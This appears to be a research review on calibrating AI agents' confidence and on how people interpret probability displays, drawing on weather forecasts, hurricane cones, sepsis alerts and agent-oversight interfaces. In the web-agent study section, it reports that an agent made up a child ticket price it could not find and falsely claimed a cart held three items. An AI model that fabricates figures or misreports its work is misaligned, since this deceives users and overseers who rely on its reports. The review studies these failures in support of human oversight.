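The first number raises or lowers all the ratings, and the second spreads them out or pulls them together. For GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews, Kaddour and colleagues found that this correction reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, while looking for bugs only reduced it to 0.30. But the ranking stays the same as long as b is positive, so the AUROC was still 0.58. The corrected ratings would be right on average but would give little help in choosing which repairs to check.

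A correction can fail when the agent or its work changes. By a rough estimate from Suvarna and colleagues' figures, subtracting each model's average error on the easier tasks would leave it only two or three points too optimistic on the harder ones. But applying GLM-5.2's correction to Qwen3.5-9B would leave a gap of about 25 points. An organisation should therefore recheck the correction whenever it replaces the model.

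A more elaborate method, from *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026), uses the whole record of the agent's steps. It calculates 48 features from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, such as how they changed between steps and how low they were at the end. A simple formula turns these features into an estimated chance of success. On graduate-level science questions, this reduced the ECE from 0.45 for the agent's stated confidence to 0.10, and raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.71. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ECE fell from 0.66 to 0.03, but the AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64, so most of the drop in ECE probably came from lowering every estimate to match a low success rate.

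The same calibrator can fail badly on unfamiliar tasks. When Zhang, Xiong and Wu fitted it to a multiple-choice exam and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam, the ECE was 0.50 instead of 0.03. The AUROC barely changed, so the calibrator ranked the answers about as well but gave them the wrong probabilities. Moving it between two sets of factual questions did not cause this problem.

A calibrator trained on seven sets of questions had an ECE of 0.12 on GAIA, a set of tasks that require planning and tool use. One trained on GAIA itself, with less data, had a slightly worse ECE of 0.14 but ranked the answers better.

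Predictors that are accurate on average can also be unreliable for the agent an operator is using. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, trained software to predict from the first part of a coding attempt whether the attempt would succeed, then applied it to agents it hadn't seen. The errors were mostly small, but confident predictions of success for GPT-5 mini were off by about 14 points, and confident predictions of failure for Claude Opus 4.6 by about 11.

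Finally, developers can train the agent to predict its own failure. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, for accurate ratings during a household text game. The reward for each rating c was

1 − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true chance is 30%, a rating of 80% earns 0.54 on average and a rating of 30% earns 0.79, so the agent does best by giving the true probability.

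The ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the training, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and Hathidara notes that much of the improvement came from learning how rare success was. The AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

Training made the agent better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. This improvement would help an operator decide what to delegate more than when to interrupt. When Hathidara retrained the agent for a second text game, it did get better at judging attempts during their first few steps. Because it was trained on that game, the result doesn't show that the skill carries over to unfamiliar work.

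### What inflated confidence costs

Suppose the agent gives Plan A a 90% chance of success and Plan B 95%. A looks better, at 70 points against 52. If A's figure is 13 points too high, its real chance is 77% and it is worth only 31 points. An operator who trusts the display chooses A and loses 21 points per mission. If the display showed the corrected 77%, the operator would choose B, because A is the better plan only above 84%.

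An agent that overestimates one plan's chance of success probably overestimates the other's too. The next table shows both chances lowered by the gaps that Suvarna and colleagues measured on the easier tasks.

| Both figures too high by | Plan A is really worth | Plan B is really worth | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 70 | 52 | A |
| 13 points | 31 | 31 | Almost equal |
| 22 points | 4 | 17 | B |
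| 38 points | −44 | −9 | Neither |

If the error is 13 points, plan A is almost as good as plan B, although both are much worse than they look. If the error is 38 points, the operator should refuse both plans, but would see nothing on the screen to indicate this.

The gap that Kaddour and colleagues found, between a predicted success rate of 77% and an actual rate of 22%, could do more damage. At 77%, Plan A seems to gain 31 points per mission on average, but at 22% it loses 134. An operator who could choose a reliable Plan B would do so at either figure, so the error would be harmless. If the only alternative were to do nothing, the operator would accept Plan A and take the loss.

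### Do people notice?

Most people don't notice an AI's moderate overconfidence without help. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs, first alone and then with an AI's answer and confidence rating. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

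Only 26% of people with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. The misuse rate in this group was 41%, compared with 28% among people who saw calibrated ratings. People with the underconfident AI rejected more of its correct answers. Advice raised accuracy by 12 percentage points when the ratings were calibrated, but by only about 7 in each of the other groups.

In a second experiment with 126 other people, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave feedback after each practice photograph. This time 74% recognised the overconfidence. People accepted wrong advice less often, but they also rejected correct advice more often, and their final accuracy didn't improve significantly. The warning seems to have made them distrust the AI's answers as well as its ratings. A display that corrects the number avoids this problem, because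 the operator doesn't have to guess how much to discount it.

People can learn to make the correction themselves with enough feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an AI's confidence in its answers about moving dots and asked whether each answer was right. The dots were split equally between two colours, so the confidence rating was the only useful clue. Participants learned the result after each of 50 trials. With an overconfident AI, they judged its answers correctly 55% of the time in the first ten trials and 87% in the last ten. With an underconfident AI, they improved from 62% to 88%.

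Li and Steyvers explain this with the formula used in Platt scaling, proposing that people gradually adjust its parameters, a and b, after each mistake. Participants found it much harder to learn that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. In that condition, 44% of participants were still right at most 60% of the time in the last 20 trials.

This experiment made learning unusually easy. Someone who used the ratings perfectly could have been right 97% of the time, far more often than anyone could be with the agents' ratings described above. Operators at work would also take longer to notice a moderate error in the ratings. They would need about 80 outcomes to tell, with reasonable certainty, a true success rate of 70% from a displayed 80%.

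An agent's stated confidence can also affect operators' confidence in themselves. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the AI's, and that the effect could last after the AI was no longer involved. An overconfident agent could therefore make operators too sure of their own judgement just when they need to question its advice. In the study, immediate feedback on whether decisions were correct reduced the shift towards the AI's confidence.

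## Observation of deployed systems and surveys of their users

Most of the experiments lasted an hour or two and put little at risk, so they can't show whether people come to understand a display after seeing it for years, or how people use one when a real patient or house is in danger. Weather forecasting has the longest record of such use, because American newspapers and broadcasters began giving the public numerical chances of rain in 1965.

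### What people think "30% chance of rain" means

Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in public places in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens what that forecast meant. The choices were that it would rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. The last is correct, because the forecast means that when conditions are like today's, at least a little rain falls the next day in 3 cases out of 10.

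About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose the correct answer. In the European cities only a fifth to a third did, and the most common answer was that it would rain 30% of the time. When asked which answer was the least appropriate, Europeans most often picked the correct one. A few people thought that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain. Anyone who reads the percentage as the share of the day or region that will get rain believes that rain is certain. A farmer who misread a 20% forecast this way might put off a harvest and lose part of the crop.

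People learned little from years of seeing rain forecasts given as probabilities. The share of correct answers was no higher in the European cities where these forecasts had been used longest, and people who had lived with them for more of their lives did only slightly better (correlation 0.2). This is surprising because about seven in ten forecasts of a 30% chance of rain should be followed by a completely dry day, which contradicts the answer that it will rain "30% of the time". Official explanations didn't always help. The Dutch weather service's website described a chance of 30% to 70% as both "possible" and "in some places".

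Part of the poor result comes from the wording of the question. In *Not as gloomy as we thought*, Juanchich and Sirota (2018) found that many people couldn't make sense of the phrase "days like tomorrow". Juanchich and Sirota replaced it with an answer about the share of tomorrow's forecasts that predict rain, since forecasters run many simulations of the next day's weather. Of 114 American online workers, 59% chose this answer, and in a second question 73% recognised that it might not rain at all. Leaving out people who wrote their own answer, 67% were correct, compared with 53% of similar workers in an earlier study with the old wording. In a 2008 US survey that asked the question in two slightly different ways, 29% of people were correct on one version, 19% on the other, and 7% on both. Answers this inconsistent are a poor measure of how many people misunderstand the forecast.

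Misunderstanding what a "chance of rain" means also seems to make little difference to what people do. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people at what chance of rain they would take an umbrella on an hour-long errand. The average was 56% among those who chose the correct answer, 54% among those who chose "time" and 51% among those who chose "region". These answers are only what people said they would do, but they are consistent with the road-salting experiment, in which untrained people made better decisions with a numerical probability. The surveys therefore only weakly support the Army report's claim that numerical probabilities are confusing.

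People need to know what a percentage is a percentage of. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who told patients that they had a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem from the antidepressant Prozac. Many thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters, until the psychiatrist began saying that three to five of every 10 patients had problems. An operator could similarly take "80% success" to mean that 80% of the cargo will arrive. "In 8 of 10 missions like this one, all the cargo arrives" is harder to misread in that way.

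### What the wider weather research adds

Ripberger, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities*, collected 327 studies of how people respond to probabilities, from weather forecasting and other fields, in a review designed to be updated. Nearly all the studies that compared a probability with a single-value forecast found that the probability improved people's decisions, trust or understanding. The journal version, *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts* (2022), concludes that average people can use probabilities if forecasters present them well, and that doing so generally improves decisions. Some forecasters still doubt that people can, and another review, *People don't understand probabilities* (2024), calls this belief a significant obstacle to giving the public probability information.

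Much of this evidence comes from experiments and from what people say they intend to do, so it doesn't establish what people do in a real storm. Ripberger and colleagues also note that participants in studies of numerical formats are rarely representative of the US population.

Research on forecasts has found that people tend to think a forecast is more accurate when it gives the larger of two equivalent numbers, such as a 70% chance of sun instead of a 30% chance of rain. An agent that displays "80% success" may therefore get more trust than one that displays "20% failure", although the two mean the same thing. People also worry more about a moderate risk when the forecast has just risen from low than when it has just fallen from high. An operator who watches an agent's rating change during a mission may react to the direction of the change as well as to the current figure.

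### The hurricane cone

The US National Hurricane Center publishes a map with a white cone that widens ahead of a storm. To draw the cone, forecasters put a circle around each predicted position of the storm's centre, large enough to cover two-thirds of their errors over the previous five years, and join the circles. The centre should therefore fall outside a given circle about one time in three. The cone doesn't show how large the storm is, and dangerous weather often extends well beyond it.

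Evans, Broad and colleagues (2021), in *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Evaluate Public Comprehension of the "Cone of Uncertainty"*, showed the map to 2,847 Florida residents in an online survey and asked true-or-false questions about it:

| Mistaken belief | Share who held it |
|---|---|
| The map shows the forecast size of the storm | 44% |
| The map shows where damage will occur | 40% |
| Forecasters expect no damage outside the cone | 48% |
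| The cone shows every possible path of the storm's centre | 48% |
| The dotted part of the cone shows the storm at its largest | 58% |

Only 18% of people answered all four general questions about the cone correctly. But someone guessing at random would get about half of the true-or-false questions wrong, so the 48% error rate may reflect guessing more than a firm belief. Some participants were probably careless. They received $1.05 for 55 questions, and more of them were "most worried" about a tropical depression (29%) than about a major hurricane (26%). The sample was also young, and younger people made more mistakes. The survey may therefore exaggerate how badly Floridians as a whole read the cone, but it is good evidence that many had not learned what the cone means from living with it.

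The Center changed its standard map in May 2026. According to the National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-27* (2026), the new version adds storm watches and warnings for inland areas and shows all five days of the forecast in solid white. The old map used dots for days 4 and 5, so the change removes the feature that most people in the survey misread.

The notice cites feedback from the 2024 and 2025 hurricane seasons as the basis for adopting the new map. ClickOrlando's *Here's how NHC's experimental forecast cone faired during 2024 season* (2025) quotes the Center's director, Michael Brennan, describing the feedback as "overall pretty positive". But people can like a map they misread, and those who comment may not be typical users.

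A survey of people in Florida and Georgia tested understanding more directly, using both the traditional map and the version with inland warnings. According to Florida State University's *FSU study finds new hurricane graphic helps people identify watch areas*, the new version helped people find the areas under a watch, but not those under a warning. It didn't change how much risk people perceived or whether they planned to protect themselves. This isn't necessarily a failure, since a good map should worry people in the danger area more and everyone else less, which could leave the average unchanged.

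During 2026 the National Hurricane Center also tried out a cone that uses ellipses instead of circles, to separate errors in the storm's speed from errors in its direction, and that covers 90% of past errors instead of 67%, according to its *Experimental Tropical Cyclone Forecast Cone Graphic*. PreventionWeb reports that the 67% figure was a compromise between a cone that was too narrow and one that was too broad, and that separating the two kinds of error makes it possible to alert more people without covering much more territory. The new cone could help even if nobody understands it any better than the old one, because people tend to treat the edge of a range as the edge of the danger, and moving the edge outwards leaves fewer people just beyond it who wrongly feel safe.

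The Center expects each ellipse to contain the storm's centre 90% of the time, but the actual rate depends on how the Center sets the ellipse's size. If each axis covered 90% of the errors in its own direction, and the two errors were independent and normally distributed, the ellipse would contain the centre only about 74% of the time. An agent's designers would face the same problem with an ellipse around a vehicle's position, and should check the ellipse's coverage against past missions.

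Researchers can't tell from evacuation figures how well the hurricane forecast cone works. Everyone in a storm's path can see the same map, and they also hear from officials, broadcasters and neighbours. Without a comparable group that saw a different map, researchers can't separate the map's effect from the influence of these other sources.

### A sepsis alert in five hospitals

Hospitals record what staff do after each computer alert, and these records can provide better evidence about behaviour. The TREWS system estimates patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the risk is high. Katharine Henry and colleagues (2022) analysed two years of its use in five hospitals. Doctors and other senior clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those, or about 34% of all alerts. The system flagged 82% of the 9,805 sepsis cases that the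 researchers identified afterwards.

A confirmation rate of 34% could reflect good or poor judgment by staff. If a third of the alerts were correct, staff might have confirmed exactly those, or they might have confirmed mostly false alarms. To tell which, researchers have to compare the response to each alert with whether the patient had sepsis. Even that diagnosis can depend on the response, because a patient who gets antibiotics early may never develop the clearest signs.

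Among patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged, those whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours got their first antibiotic order about 1.85 hours sooner than the others. In a related study of 6,877 patients, Roy Adams and colleagues (2022) found that the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians confirmed the alert quickly. Both teams adjusted for how ill the patients were. But clinicians may have confirmed alerts faster when the sepsis was already obvious or the ward was quiet, and those patients might have got faster treatment without any alert.

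These figures are also weak evidence about the display itself, because no comparison group used a different one. A simple red light might have worked just as well. In the simulated chemical plant, by contrast, Wiczorek and colleagues could compare alarms because they gave people different ones and knew which containers were faulty.

Experience may have helped the hospital staff. Those who had dealt with an alert before were more likely to confirm alerts for patients who had sepsis. But this could also be because clinicians who found the system useful kept responding to it.

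An operator's record of accepting and rejecting an agent's plans would be even harder to interpret. Suppose an operator accepts 70 of 100 plans, and 63 of those succeed. The agent's success rate looks like 90%, but nobody knows how the 30 rejected plans would have turned out. The true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 63%, if every rejected plan would have failed, to 93%, if every one would have succeeded. To find out, an organisation could carry out a random sample of the rejected plans if failure would have only minor consequences, but would otherwise have to use a simulator.

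### What software agents show their users

People who use software agents usually see a lot about what the agent is doing and little about how likely it is to fail. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 systems, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and several research prototypes. They were looking for features that regulators could require, and found six common design patterns:

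- a visible record of the agent's reasoning, plans and actions
- controls for interrupting the agent or taking over
- a "watch mode", in which the user has to supervise the agent on sensitive sites such as a bank's
- rules that the user can set, for example about when the agent must ask for approval
- a memory that the user can inspect and edit
- a sandbox, which is a closed-off environment that limits what the agent can affect

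None of these patterns shows uncertainty or the odds of success. Requests for approval come closest, but they mark an action as important, not as likely to go wrong. In the two-plan example, this is like telling the operator that 200 points are at stake but not giving the 80%.

Feng and colleagues looked for recurring patterns, so individual products may do more. One example is the coding agent Devin, which was not in their sample. In 2025 its maker, Cognition, introduced green, yellow and red ratings of the agent's confidence that it can do a task. A user could delegate the green tasks and look more closely at the red ones, but would need to know how often tasks of each colour succeed to judge whether one is worth the risk.

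A general notice that an agent can make mistakes is the same for every task, so it cannot replace a rating. Ripberger and colleagues report that equally broad statements that nobody can ever know the weather for sure can undermine trust in forecasts.

Feng and colleagues recommend that regulators start with features that makers have little commercial reason to provide, such as information about whether a sandbox is still secure, which few products display. The same argument could apply to an agent's failure rate. But a rule that only required agents to state their confidence could do harm, since many of them greatly overestimate their chances of success. Regulators would also have to require makers to check the stated confidence against results.

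### Checking a web agent's work

Without a rating, users have to find an agent's mistakes by reading the record of what it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines how well people do this with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that carries out tasks in a web browser. It reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents.

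In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child price and estimated it. Only three of these participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the right answer. In another task, a participant read that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, though the cart held only two.

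The estimated price is a good case for an uncertainty display. The agent had failed to find a figure and made one up, so software could have flagged the missing figure next to the final answer. The false report about the cart is harder to flag, because the record contained no sign of a problem.

The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. People rejected 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short explanation linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different questions, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

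For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the list of requirements. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement took the user to the relevant part of the record. The researchers made these marks by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met also got a green tick.

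Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original record and four with the new display. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the first two rows below were calculated from the published averages.

| | Original record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| All decisions correct | 73% | 77% |
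| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when rejecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display didn't help people catch more mistakes. The small rise in accuracy came entirely from people accepting two more correct answers. They caught mistakes faster with the new display, but were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. Both differences are uncertain because there were so few participants. The 95% interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes it.

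In two larger experiments, people also checked less without making better decisions when given Villavicencio and colleagues' diagram of a language model's reasoning or Loft and colleagues' more transparent vehicle aid. A tidy account of an agent's work can evidently make people feel that someone has already checked the work. One of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants complained that the green ticks made the agent look 100% confident. A confidence rating beside each tick might have helped, since search agents' ratings of their finished answers are too high but still distinguish right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

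A better record makes it easier to find out what an agent did. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) asked eight people factual questions about agents' work, such as how long each part had taken. With a new interface, they took 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and got 93% right instead of 80%, though one very low score brought down the 80% figure. They didn't have to judge whether the agent's work was correct. Faster access to the record wasn't enough for Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants, who had to make that judgment.

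Participants in the web-agent study had about five minutes per answer, knew that some answers were wrong and could redo the task themselves. Several said they would put in less effort in everyday life. People at work may therefore accept more than the 11 in 24 wrong answers that these participants accepted, especially if they are watching several agents.

Companies that sell agents could run a much larger test by showing confidence ratings to a randomly chosen half of their users. They would have to check a random sample of the work themselves, including work that users rejected, because users could report higher satisfaction in surveys and accept more of the work while missing just as many mistakes.
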